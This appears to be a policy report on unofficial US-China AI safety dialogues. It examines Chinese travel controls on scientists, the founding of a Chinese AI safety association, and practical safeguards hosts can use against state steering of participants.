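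The 2015 rules came out of Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption and waste, not an effort to keep scholars away from foreign ideas. They also forbid professors to bring their spouses. The ministry has also loosened some controls. According to the British Council, earlier guidance let universities set their own plans for academic travel, and around 2019 the ministry gave 75 leading universities more power to approve trips. Zhang doubts that this helped much, because universities that fear trouble can be as strict as the ministry.

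Conferences inside China need approval too, and a 2013 ministry document called for strict limits on those held by foreign non-governmental organisations. The IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Shanghai presumably needed an official's permission. Officials can influence a meeting without refusing permission, because organisers will avoid proposing anything likely to be refused.

Some institutions add their own rules. Jia Qingguo, a former dean at Peking University, listed several in a 2021 reform proposal. One required at least two Chinese colleagues to be present at any meeting with a foreigner and to write a detailed record afterwards. Another allowed no more than two meetings a year with the same foreigner. Zhang treats these as anecdotes, probably from Jia's own field of international relations.

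Online meetings are restricted too. Since 2020 many Chinese universities have required 15 days' notice to attend a foreign webinar and three months' notice to organise one. In March 2022 officials stopped at least five scholars in China from taking part online in an Asian studies conference in Honolulu, according to NPR's *China tightens restrictions and bars scholars from international conferences* (2022). Some told the other panellists they were withdrawing for "medical reasons". Police visited another scholar who had already presented a paper and asked questions for hours, partly because they thought the paper's title was "incorrect". NPR read the paper and found that it covered none of the usual forbidden subjects.

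### Warnings from the security ministry

The Ministry of State Security keeps lists of organisations that need extra protection against spies. Its *Regulations on Counter-Espionage Security Precautions* (2021) require listed organisations to train staff before they travel and interview them when they return, as Mai reported in Hong Kong. A laboratory that does secret work could well be on a list.

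The ministry also warns the public directly. Purbrick (2025), in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, counted 269 posts on the ministry's social media account that year. In one, a Chinese researcher visiting a foreign university accepts paid consulting work, sells classified data to the spy who offered it, and is arrested. In another, the ministry tells travellers not to reveal their employer or research field, though scientists can hardly avoid doing so at a dialogue. The South China Morning Post reported another warning about foreign "scholars" who do no research.

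These fears are not baseless. In May 2025, as Purbrick notes, the CIA released two polished recruitment videos aimed at Chinese citizens.

### Tighter rules for AI experts

Zhang found that natural scientists were freer than political scientists because their work seldom touches on ideology. AI researchers have been losing that advantage since early 2025, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. GZERO Media (2025) stressed that this was a warning, not an official ban. According to Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, the officials feared that experts might reveal secrets or that a foreign government might detain them as bargaining chips. Canada had arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018.

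Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* is the fullest account of the official limits on travel. Business people who still went to the West had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, what they had done and whom they had met. DeepSeek's founder turned down an invitation to the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

For some, the earlier advice has since become a requirement. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Academics and public employees had faced such controls for years, but extending them to private companies was new, as Nusca (2026) also reported in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*. By late September some executives' spouses and children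 needed permission as well, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's summary of a later Bloomberg story.

Public employees face wider limits. The New York Times' *China tightens leash on foreign travel for govt employees* reported that authorities had banned business trips abroad for "ordinary research, exchange and study". Yet Tsinghua scientists signed the IDAIS statement in London in April 2026, so either someone approved their trip or the ban did not cover it.

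Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced a new regulation on leaving the country, which took effect on 15 September 2026. The text, available in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), includes two grounds for an exit ban that could apply to scientists. The authorities can impose a ban of six months to three years on a citizen whose illegal activities abroad endanger national security and interests. They can also ban someone who has broken export control or technology rules in a way that may endanger "technological security", and the regulation sets no maximum length for this ban. They need not tell the person why if an explanation could affect national security.

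The lawyers Song and Guan point out that the technology ban requires an actual violation, and that nobody may lose the right to travel merely because of their job or employer. But officials seem to impose the approvals Bloomberg describes on people because they are important, whether or not they have violated anything. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the authorities can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

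### Caution without instructions

Suppose a draft statement includes a sentence criticising governments that use AI for surveillance. A professor from Beijing who supports it may have to explain it in a written report the following week, and perhaps a colleague will file a report too. If the sentence reaches the Chinese internet, officials or angry strangers may also make trouble for the professor. The professor can avoid these risks by saying that the sentence is off the subject. No official has to order this, and the foreign participants see only a colleague who prefers short statements.

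Unpredictability makes people more careful than the written rules require. The scholar police questioned in 2022 had avoided every well-known forbidden subject. Wang Wen of Renmin University, whom Zhang cites, says Chinese scholars avoid sensitive debates because they find it hard to use language foreigners will accept while keeping to the official narrative. They also have little to gain from taking part, since foreign contacts don't count towards promotion.

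Pressure of this kind should mostly make scientists avoid certain subjects. It gives them no particular reason to propose a paragraph about "unilateral coercive measures", as someone acting on instructions might well do. The IDAIS statements omit surveillance and contain almost none of Beijing's distinctive demands, which fits caution better than instructions, though scientists with no interest in politics would have produced much the same texts.

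A 2015 Chinese policy document, also in Zhang's study, gives think tanks the general task of practising public diplomacy and strengthening China's "international voice". This applies more to Tsinghua's foreign policy scholars than to its computer scientists. Neither this task nor the duty to do united front work is evidence of instructions for a particular meeting.

Jia complained that the restrictions on travel abroad make it harder to tell "the Chinese story". If promoting Chinese views were Beijing's main concern, it would send its most persuasive people abroad as often as possible. It evidently considers contact with foreigners too risky to do so.

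Beijing fears both losing secrets and talent and letting in foreign ideas. The recent limits on AI experts address the first fear, and would make sense even if contact abroad never changed a Chinese scientist's views. The fear of foreign ideas shows more clearly in the treatment of social scientists. In 2014 the Party's disciplinary body accused the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences of being ideologically infiltrated by foreign forces. A 1981 code of conduct forbids officials to form personal relations with foreigners, though Zhang observes that literal enforcement would have made most academic exchange of the past four decades impossible.

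### How China got an AI safety institute

The best evidence that ideas from the dialogues also reach Beijing is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews, traces the association's origins to a small group of well-connected experts. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng are among the association's leading figures, and Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, became its public champion. All four had taken part in international discussions of AI risk, and Yao, Xue and Zeng had signed IDAIS statements.

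The model for the Association came from abroad. In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, which a Chinese delegation attended. In June 2024, Max Tegmark of MIT raised the subject at a conference in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists said they liked the idea of a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. The Association held its launch alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Its founding text called for a scientific consensus on "risks and red lines".

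Its founders borrowed their three stated activities (testing, research and setting standards) from the British institute, but followed Canada and France in linking existing institutions instead of creating a new agency. This meant the government did not have to choose among competing institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members at the launch, including Tsinghua, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Beijing institute that Zeng directs was not among them.

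Beijing seems to have supported the Association mainly so that China could take part in international work on AI safety, a view Singer and colleagues share. When ten governments' institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024, China had no institute to send, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. DigiChina quotes the Association as describing its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with institutes abroad. The Association's name also depends on the audience, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese.

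After the Shanghai conference of July 2025, some of the same researchers reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the Association still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. They called it an "engagement platform". By then, an official of China's economic planning agency had confirmed that the government backed the Association.

The Association is evidence of influence in both directions. Foreign institutes gave Chinese experts an idea, and the experts persuaded their government to support it. But the Association speaks for China abroad, and some of its leaders also attend dialogues as independent scientists, so a foreign colleague may reasonably want to know in which capacity Xue is speaking.

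### Did the dialogues change official language?

Singer and colleagues go further and suggest that the group may have influenced Xi. In April 2025, two months after the Paris launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". The timing fits that suggestion, but the connection looks weaker in a longer list of dates drawn from their study, MIRI's collection of Chinese statements and the documents compared earlier.

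| Date | Source | Relevant language |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Science ministry's ethical norms | AI "always under human control" |
| July 2023 | China's UN ambassador | Warning and response systems, to prevent "risks beyond human control" |
| 20 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI that "always remains under human control" |
| 31 October 2023 | IDAIS, Ditchley | The danger of "uncontrolled frontier AI development" |
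| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Five red lines |
| February 2025 | The Association's founding text | "Red lines" and early warning thresholds |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | "Risk warning, and emergency response" |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Emergency response, but no red lines |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Loss of human control, listed as a risk |
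| July 2026 | Xi Jinping in Shanghai | Early warning, and measures to "forestall loss of control" |

IDAIS cannot have introduced Chinese officials to the idea of human control, because the science ministry was using it two years before the first IDAIS meeting. Chinese experts may have introduced it, since Xue chaired the advisory body that produced the 2021 norms. It is less clear where those experts got the idea. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and they could read foreign papers without attending a dialogue.

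The Politburo's wording is not new either. Zhang Jun, the UN ambassador, had asked for warning and response systems 21 months earlier, at a Security Council meeting that Zeng also addressed. But by 2025, higher-ranking officials were using such language. Experts around the Association may have contributed to that change, and DeepSeek's success that January may have too, since it gave Chinese leaders powerful domestic models to worry about, as Singer and colleagues themselves argue.

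The phrase "red lines" would be better evidence because it is more distinctive. It appeared in the scientists' statement in Beijing and, eleven months later, in the founding text of a state-backed association with some of the same people. That order is consistent with influence, but establishing cause would require drafts or testimony of the kind historians have for some of the Soviet scientists. The phrase does not appear in the government's own later Action Plan. The dialogues apparently helped the idea spread among Chinese experts, but there is no proof that it reached officials above them.

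The clearest example of Chinese borrowing has little to do with unofficial dialogues. In May 2024, AI companies at a summit in Seoul promised to set risk thresholds for their most powerful models. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic version that, according to AI Frontiers, closely mirrored those promises. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also used the British institute's software to test models. Copying a method is stronger evidence of influence than using the same phrase. However, DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed their commitments in July 2025, and by then none of the Chinese companies that had joined the Seoul promises, in 2024 or later, had fulfilled them.

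### What officials mean by safety

The China Media Project, which analyses Chinese media and political language, warns foreigners against assuming that China shares their idea of AI safety. Its reasons are that the Party's political goals limit what Chinese scientists and companies can do, and that official safety rules put the Party's security first.

Its main example is a set of standards that the internet regulator released in March 2025. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions every month. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to the state. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the safety commitments helped to write these standards.

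The project also asked three approved chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and praised the government's efforts instead.

This makes the words "AI safety" in a Chinese official document poor evidence of the scientists' influence. In July 2024, for example, the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. *The Economist*, in an article that MIRI cites, read this as Xi's clearest signal yet that he took fears of catastrophe seriously. But the official explanation of the decision, according to Singer and colleagues, mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". The official usage does not show that the scientists themselves mean censorship when they talk about safety. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said that "we are going to be eliminated" if people did nothing about AI.

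The April 2026 version of MIRI's collection supports a more hopeful reading. It quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", and China's UN ambassador, who said that people must be able to "press the stop button". Because senior officials chose to say these things to foreign audiences, it is awkward for Beijing to dismiss AI safety later.

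The collection is less useful for judging who influenced whom. It mixes government statements with those of scientists such as Zeng and Yao, and contains many more declarations than measures. It also dates the Association's founding to June 2025, which would be after the Politburo session the Association is supposed to have influenced. The phrase "reckless competition" appears in both the scientists' Ditchley statement and the translation of Ding's remarks, but an interpreter may have chosen Ding's wording.

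### What Western governments want

Western governments also have their own aims in these talks. Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit, despite strong objections, because it thought a meeting on the most dangerous AI needed China there. Washington has been more doubtful about technical cooperation, partly because it fears helping China improve technology with military uses. In March 2025 it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the Association's members, on a trade blacklist. The listing gives American scientists a reason to avoid talking to the academy, though it does not forbid them to.

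Some former American officials value the talks as a source of information. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco in July 2026 that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

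Chu was speaking about talks between governments, and she no longer works for one. But if a retired Chinese official had said the same about American laboratories, critics in Washington would have quoted it repeatedly. China's security ministry could use her remarks in its next warning about foreign scholars. The travel limits also make the information she wants harder to get. Many of the engineers who know most about China's successes and failures work at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, where leading AI staff now need permission to go abroad.

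## How can hosts and participants detect and resist steering?

A host can't see a guest's instructions, only what the guest says, what they refuse to sign and what they publish at home. Any of these can be evidence of steering, but the evidence is weaker the more often people without instructions do the same thing.

### Why agreement with Beijing proves so little

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that officials have asked one in five Chinese participants at a dialogue to promote the official position, and that 90% of these "tasked" participants would argue for a central UN role in AI. Suppose also that 60% of the other Chinese participants would argue for it too, because they believe in it or because it is safe to say.

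Out of 100 such participants, 20 are tasked, and 18 of them argue for the UN. So do 48 of the other 80. Of the 66 people who make the argument, then, 18 are tasked, or about 27%. The chance that any participant was tasked was 20% before anyone spoke, so a host learns very little from hearing the argument.

Now suppose a participant refuses to sign any text that lacks an official slogan, such as Xi's "community with a shared future for mankind". If half of the tasked participants and 5% of the others would do this, 10 tasked people and 4 others refuse, so the chance that someone who refuses is tasked is about 71%.

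| What the host observes | Tasked, out of 20 | Others, out of 80 | Chance that the person is tasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for a UN role | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| Does not argue for it | 2 | 32 | 6% |
| Refuses to sign without a slogan | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Is willing to sign without one | 10 | 76 | 12% |

How strongly a behaviour suggests tasking depends on the ratio between its rate among tasked participants and its rate among the others. The odds that a participant is tasked start at 1 to 4. Tasked participants are 1.5 times as likely as the others to argue for the UN, so that argument raises the odds to 1.5 to 4. They are ten times as likely to refuse to sign, so a refusal raises the odds to 10 to 4. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

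Nobody knows the real rates, and the estimate depends heavily on them. If officials task only one participant in 20, a refusal to drop a slogan raises the chance that the participant is tasked to about 34%. If they task one in five, but 20% of the others would also refuse because they would have to explain the missing slogan to a superior, the chance is about 38%. A participant who demands a slogan in the morning and again in the afternoon has given the host only one piece of evidence.

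Even at 71%, the suspicion has a 29% chance of being wrong, which is far too high for an accusation. The host seldom needs to make one, because a slogan that adds nothing to the text should stay out whether the person who wants it is under orders or just nervous.

The same reasoning applies to an American who defends chip controls. Plenty of Americans would defend them without being asked, so the defence is poor evidence that the Commerce Department requested it.

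### Signs at each stage

From the invitations to the publicity, some behaviour is more telling than mere agreement, but all of it can be innocent.

| Stage | Sign | Innocent explanation | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | A partner demands that the host drop a named guest | The partner fears that officials will cancel its own trip | Asking who objects, and why |
| Agenda | A partner strikes out a topic it had accepted | Its expert on the topic has dropped out | Offering to find another speaker |
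| Discussion | Several people use identical wording | They read the same documents or share an interpreter | Asking each of them for an example |
| Wording | Someone insists on a fixed phrase | The phrase is safe at home and a paraphrase might not be | Offering plainer words with the same meaning |
| Wording and omissions | Someone reopens a settled sentence after a call home | An employer's lawyer or a better translator found a problem | Asking for a reason that others can assess |
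| Breaks and dinners | Someone asks a guest to lobby a government | Scientists everywhere want colleagues to talk to ministers | Seeing whether the request concerns one pending decision |
| Publicity | A report at home misstates the text | A press officer wrote it in a hurry | Asking for a correction |

Several of these signs are well documented outside AI. The Hoover Institution's study of Chinese influence drew on 2018 interviews with 17 analysts at 11 American think tanks. Before a speech by Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Washington, the Chinese embassy asked one think tank for the guest list and then demanded that it disinvite several people, including a senior China scholar. The think tank refused. Another lost the chance to host Wang because it would not drop a Taiwanese speaker from a separate event. Someone advised a think tank to exclude a well-known China specialist if it wanted a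 meeting with Fu Ying to go ahead. The analysts said hosts reject most such demands and the events usually take place as planned.

Identical wording is weaker evidence of steering than it appears. The analysts complained of stock slogans and talking points, but they attributed these largely to Chinese participants' fear of saying something in front of their Chinese colleagues that might cause trouble at home. People also tend to overestimate how organised the other side is. Peter Jones, who has run many Track II meetings, once had two groups in a room who each believed that their own side's politics was messy and the other side's was orderly.

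Calls home for instructions are the least documented sign of steering, because the organisers of AI dialogues don't publish their drafts. Such calls are normal in official negotiations. They are less usual at a scientists' meeting, but many participants have employers who care what they sign, and a researcher at an American AI company might make the same kind of call to the company's lawyers.

A request to lobby is stronger evidence of steering when it is specific, such as the one Chinese officers reportedly made at the Sanya Initiative about a Pentagon report. General hopes of influence are weaker evidence. Fu Ying reportedly told one group that she hoped some of its members would enter the American government, since otherwise the project would not have been worth much. Western organisers also look for well-connected guests, so a hope like hers is normal, even if it sounds calculating.

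Some analysts also met Chinese visitors who came with barely disguised "shopping lists" of questions, especially before summits. These lists suggest that someone in government wants answers, but they are a sign of information-gathering, and a person who collects answers may have no interest in the joint text.

Misreporting by state media in China can be the strongest sign of steering. Xinhua once interviewed an analyst whose views were negative, then drafted a favourable opinion article in her name and planned to publish it without her approval, until she stopped it. Inventing an article can't have been a mistake made in haste. But the fault was Xinhua's, and when state media distort a dialogue's text, the Chinese scientists who signed it may be victims too.

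### Money, posts and registers

The most detailed advice for organisers comes from people close to the dialogues. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws lessons from Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, and handbooks on Track II diplomacy. Fynn Heide is a founder of the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. The paper's list of harms to avoid covers leaks of technical knowledge, excitement about powerful AI, and damage to the influence of people who worry about safety. The list doesn't include state steering, but several of the paper's recommendations help against it.

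One safeguard is to take money only from funders with no party allegiance and no reputation as hawks or doves. Cyrus Eaton's gifts damaged Pugwash's credibility in the United States because Americans thought he favoured communism. Hosts should also publish who paid, how much and on what conditions.

The conditions attached to funding matter most, and a list of donors does not reveal them. According to the Hoover interviews, Tung Chee-hwa's China-United States Exchange Foundation helped fund two books, and Tung did not interfere with the writers. For a third book, the foundation insisted that half the contributors be Chinese and that it review the manuscript, and the American scholar who had asked for the money declined it.

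Western funding should be treated the same way. An AI company gains if a joint statement burdens its rivals, and a foundation that campaigns against superintelligence gains if the statement is alarming. Chinese participants have a right to know if either is funding the dialogue.

Disclosing donors and refusing money from governments, companies and campaigners reduces the funding available to organisers. Honest donors may dislike publicity, and a small organiser may not have many foundations left to ask. If it ends up with only one, it will depend on that funder, which is the problem the University of Texas wanted to avoid.

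Hosts can easily publish participants' affiliations, but an institution's name may not reveal its ties to government. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people with their institutions, including Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and others from Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. A foreign reader is unlikely to know that the Chinese academy belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A useful list would briefly include this information, along with advisory posts such as Xue Lan's as a State Council counsellor or a Western professor's with a ministry or an AI company.

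Publishing participants' names can drive people away. Guest and colleagues see some benefit in keeping the guest list from the public, because it protects people from political attack and lets them speak freely. They suggest naming only some participants and saying openly that others attended. But this would protect someone with secret instructions just as well. A better compromise is to give everyone in the room the full list, with posts and funding, and to publish the details of those who sign.

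The Hoover Institution's *Policy Principles for Constructive Vigilance* proposes a US government office that hosts could choose to ask for confidential background on Chinese people's ties to the Party and state. The office would save an organiser weeks of research, but the organiser would depend on one government's view of the guests. Chinese scientists who heard of the enquiry might well decline to attend.

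Public registers of foreign influence are another way to disclose ties. Britain's took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS)*. Its basic tier covers people who carry out political influence activities in Britain at the direction of a foreign power. That direction can be a contract or an informal exchange of favours, and people who fail to register can face up to five years in prison, as the University of Oxford's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS)* explains. The scheme requires people to disclose the activity but doesn't prohibit it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

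A stricter tier covers Russia and Iran, according to Research Information's *UK issues guidance to counter foreign interference risks in higher education*. In March 2026 ministers were considering adding some Chinese state-owned bodies. The basic tier exempts only Ireland, so the same duty arises whether an American official directs a British professor to lobby for chip controls or a Chinese official directs one to lobby against them. An opinion article in UnHerd argued that both China and the United States belong in the stricter tier.

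Australia has had a similar public register since December 2018. The American law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, dates from 1938 and exempts people who do only genuine academic or scientific work. The exemption does not cover those who also do political work for a foreign client. Outsiders learned from filings under the act what Tung's foundation paid its lobbyists.

Registers are most useful to dialogue hosts as something to check before sending invitations. An entry shows that someone has acted for a foreign government or client, but the lack of one shows little. A closed discussion among scientists may not count as political influence, people register late, and a professor who repeats the official line out of caution isn't acting under direction and so has nothing to declare. The threat of prison may also frighten honest academics whose lawyers can't tell them whether a free trip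 counts as an exchange of favours. The UK Government's *Sector specific guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* explains to universities how the rules apply to research projects and funding.

### Choosing the guests

A host has more control over a meeting if it invites people by name, for their expertise, than if it asks an institution to send a delegation. It can set written criteria in advance, such as published work on testing models for dangerous abilities, and turn away any nominee who doesn't meet them. The same criteria should apply when a Western ministry or a donor proposes someone it favours.

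An organiser who insists on one particular scientist may get nobody. According to the analysts, the approval that Chinese institutions need before hosting foreigners can include vetting both the topics and the foreign guests. An organiser who lists three or four acceptable people for each place can still choose even if officials refuse some of them, although officials will then have shaped the list.

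Selecting participants for technical expertise also excludes people who would notice political problems, such as specialists in human rights or Chinese politics. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people with differing views of the other country. Sceptics make the conversation less pleasant, but they are more likely to ask why a paragraph was removed.

Adding countries can make the meeting feel less like a contest between two powers, but it can also favor the United States. Guest and colleagues point out that, of the ten countries producing the most AI research, only India is neither China, the United States nor a clear American ally. A host who fills the extra places purely by expertise will probably fill them with American allies.

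### A narrow technical agenda

Slogans are less useful on technical questions. For example, if a speaker claims that a method can reveal how much computing power a company used to train a model, others can test that claim, whatever the speaker's government thinks.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared four areas of work by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. It found verification and shared protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or model testing.

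A dishonest partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built verification method and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what everyone already knows, so they reveal few secrets, but they are also the area most open to politics. Bucknall and colleagues warn that the process could become "co-opted and overly politicised". They note that both states and companies use international standards to favour themselves, and they regard Chinese misuse of standard-setting as the exception. An agenda that is safe against leaks may therefore still be open to steering, so an organiser has to check for each separately.

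*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Documents from both countries showed similar concern about unreliable systems and about users not knowing how a system works. For unofficial dialogues, the paper suggests newer subjects where some agreement already exists, such as registering models, setting thresholds for computing power and using AI to make other AI safer.

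Their list is a good starting point, but it is dated. They collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material comes from a Biden executive order that the Trump administration has since withdrawn. They also acknowledge that common ground is not necessarily where dialogue is most valuable.

Choosing topics by common ground has another drawback for a host worried about steering. Of the eight kinds of risk compared, only privacy showed weak overlap between the two countries' documents. An organiser who chose topics by overlap alone would drop privacy, and probably state surveillance with it, which would suit Beijing even though nobody had asked for the omission.

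In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) chose topics by a different test, whether people could discuss them without revealing secrets. They recommend subjects such as red lines, rules for developers and published safety research. They leave open whether American export controls on China belong on the agenda. Hosts could give export controls a separate session and leave them out of the joint statement. Participants could then complain about the controls without blocking agreement on the safety text, though an angry session might disrupt later discussions.

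Both sides should agree on the topics before anyone travels. Ryan Hass, a former American official who has helped lead the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua, called the official AI talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. For an unofficial host, an agreed agenda also makes later interference easier to see, because everyone will notice if a topic is dropped a week before the meeting.

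### Drafting in two languages

The Ditchley statement used "should" in English where the Chinese used "must", apparently by accident. The easiest way to prevent such differences, accidental or deliberate, is to write both versions together. Two bilingual participants, preferably from different countries, can keep the texts side by side, and someone who hasn't seen the English version can translate the Chinese back into English. The organiser then publishes both versions at the same time.

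A glossary helps even before drafting starts, because people can use the same term to mean different things. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a Chinese safety test that put hazardous chemicals under "content security", together with gambling and pornography. American documents focus instead on whether AI makes chemical weapons easier to build. A Chinese and an American scientist could therefore agree on a sentence about chemical risks while one is thinking of banned answers and the other of a weapons programme. Guest and colleagues note that writing a shared glossary seems to have helped American and Chinese experts cooperate on nuclear security.

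All this takes time, and a dialogue may have only three days. Interpreters who understand machine learning are hard to find. Bilingual drafting gives a lot of power to the few participants who are fluent in both languages. Many of them are of Chinese origin and may face suspicion from Washington as well as pressure from Beijing.

An organiser should also keep every draft and note each change and the reason for it, without recording names. If someone later alleges that officials removed a paragraph, the record can help show what happened. A government could get hold of the file and work out who wrote what, so the organiser has to store it securely and perhaps delete it after an agreed period.

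### Room for dissent

One frightened participant can keep a sentence out of a joint statement even if all the others support it. The statement can instead record dissent by keeping the sentence and noting that some participants didn't support it.

Another method is to relieve participants of responsibility for the text. The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim report from May 2024 backed by 30 countries including China, states in its disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any individual contributor or government. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had "ultimate responsibility". If a superior objects to a paragraph in such a text, a Chinese contributor can truthfully reply that the chair is responsible for it.

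The chair's method attracts less publicity. Newspapers report IDAIS statements because famous scientists from both countries sign them, and a summary by one chair is less striking. The method also gives the chair a lot of power, so both sides have to trust the same person.

A worse risk of recording dissent is that a safeguard meant to protect Chinese participants could become a loyalty test. Once people are free to object to a sentence that criticises Beijing, a Chinese professor who doesn't object may have to explain why. Counting objections without naming anyone helps a little, but if only four participants are Chinese and the statement records four objections, readers can guess who made them. A chair's summary is safer for the most sensitive subjects.

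Confidentiality has a similar trade-off. Guest and colleagues favour the Chatham House Rule because people speak more freely under it, but they accept that it "may reduce accountability in significant and harmful ways". The biochemist Paul Berg, the main organiser at Asilomar, invited journalists. He thought their presence kept the public from seeing the scientists' recommendations as the product of a secret meeting. If a reporter attended a dialogue with Chinese participants, the discussion would probably consist of official positions.

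### Publicity, briefings and checks

Before the meeting, the partners can agree in writing how they will publicise it. They might promise to release the whole text of any joint statement in both languages at an agreed hour, to link to it whenever they quote a sentence, and never to present it as support for a policy it doesn't mention. The promise has to cover Western partners too, because they could misrepresent the statement in the way critics fear Xinhua will. A campaign group might, for example, announce that Chinese scientists had endorsed its proposed ban when they had signed a call for research.

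Such an agreement binds only the people who make it. State media will print what they like, and a Chinese institute may be unable to promise a correction if its press office answers to a Party committee. Some American analysts protect themselves by giving Chinese media only live or written interviews. After Xinhua drafted the false article, that analyst's institute stopped giving interviews to the Chinese press unless there was a special reason. The drawback of a general ban is that Chinese readers then hear about the foreigners only from other people.

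Participants also need a briefing beforehand from someone with no stake in the result. A China specialist could explain what the standard phrases mean, what Beijing and Washington each currently want from the AI talks, and what to say if someone asks for a favour. Few computer scientists know these things, and people with government experience may not either. One analyst in the Hoover interviews said of the retired American officers at Sanya that "they think they are being tough, but they are mistaken".

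Intelligence officers know more than academics about some of the dangers, but participants briefed by a security service start to look like its delegates. The State Department's discreet briefings for Pugwash scientists had that drawback. Any briefing may also make people so wary that they stop listening. Everyone should get the same briefing, including the Chinese participants, who might want to know the Western funders' aims. A separate warning for researchers with Chinese names would repeat the mistake of the China Initiative.

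After the statement is published, someone who reads Chinese should compare it with what the partner institutes, state media and ministries say about it, noting what each report adds, leaves out or attributes to the wrong person. Checking once in the first week and again a month or two later would take a few days' work and catch most problems. Someone should also check the English coverage this way, since American and British reporters also leave out sentences that weaken a story.

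The check is incomplete because some Chinese publications circulate only among officials and think tanks. One American analyst said that her favourable articles appeared openly in China while her critical ones appeared only in these internal channels. If that is common, public coverage of a dialogue will be more flattering to Beijing than the coverage officials read. It would also mean that criticism reaches officials, which is good for anyone who wants Chinese leaders to hear it.

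If the check finds a distortion, the organiser should write to the publisher and reissue the original text. Asking a Chinese participant to protest in public would put the risk on the person least able to bear it.

### The same rules for Washington

Keeping officials entirely away from a dialogue would defeat its purpose. R. David Edelman, an American who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue for seven years, values unofficial meetings as a source of ideas that governments can take up or ignore. Participants therefore need to be free to talk to officials before and after the meetings.

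A workable rule is that participants disclose any request they bring from a government. A Chinese professor could say that the foreign ministry would like a sentence on capacity building, and an American could say that the Treasury would like one on terrorists. The others can then judge the sentence on its merits. Some people will break the rule, and a Chinese participant may not be free to follow it. But hiding a request after agreeing to disclose it is better evidence of steering than not mentioning one when no rule required it.

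Americans also have reasons to be cautious. Washington's think tanks supply many of the officials in each new administration, so an expert who hopes for a post may avoid criticising chip controls. That pressure is much weaker than the fear of losing a passport, but it can still lead people to cut sentences from a draft. Organisers should therefore check for missing criticism of both Beijing and Washington.

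The Hoover principles call for reciprocity, mainly because American scholars have far less access to archives and interviews in China than Chinese scholars have in the United States. At a dialogue, reciprocity can mean that each side discloses the same information and has the same right to propose guests and topics. Vetting Chinese speakers' papers in advance would also be reciprocal, since it would copy one of Beijing's restrictions, but it would make the meeting worse.

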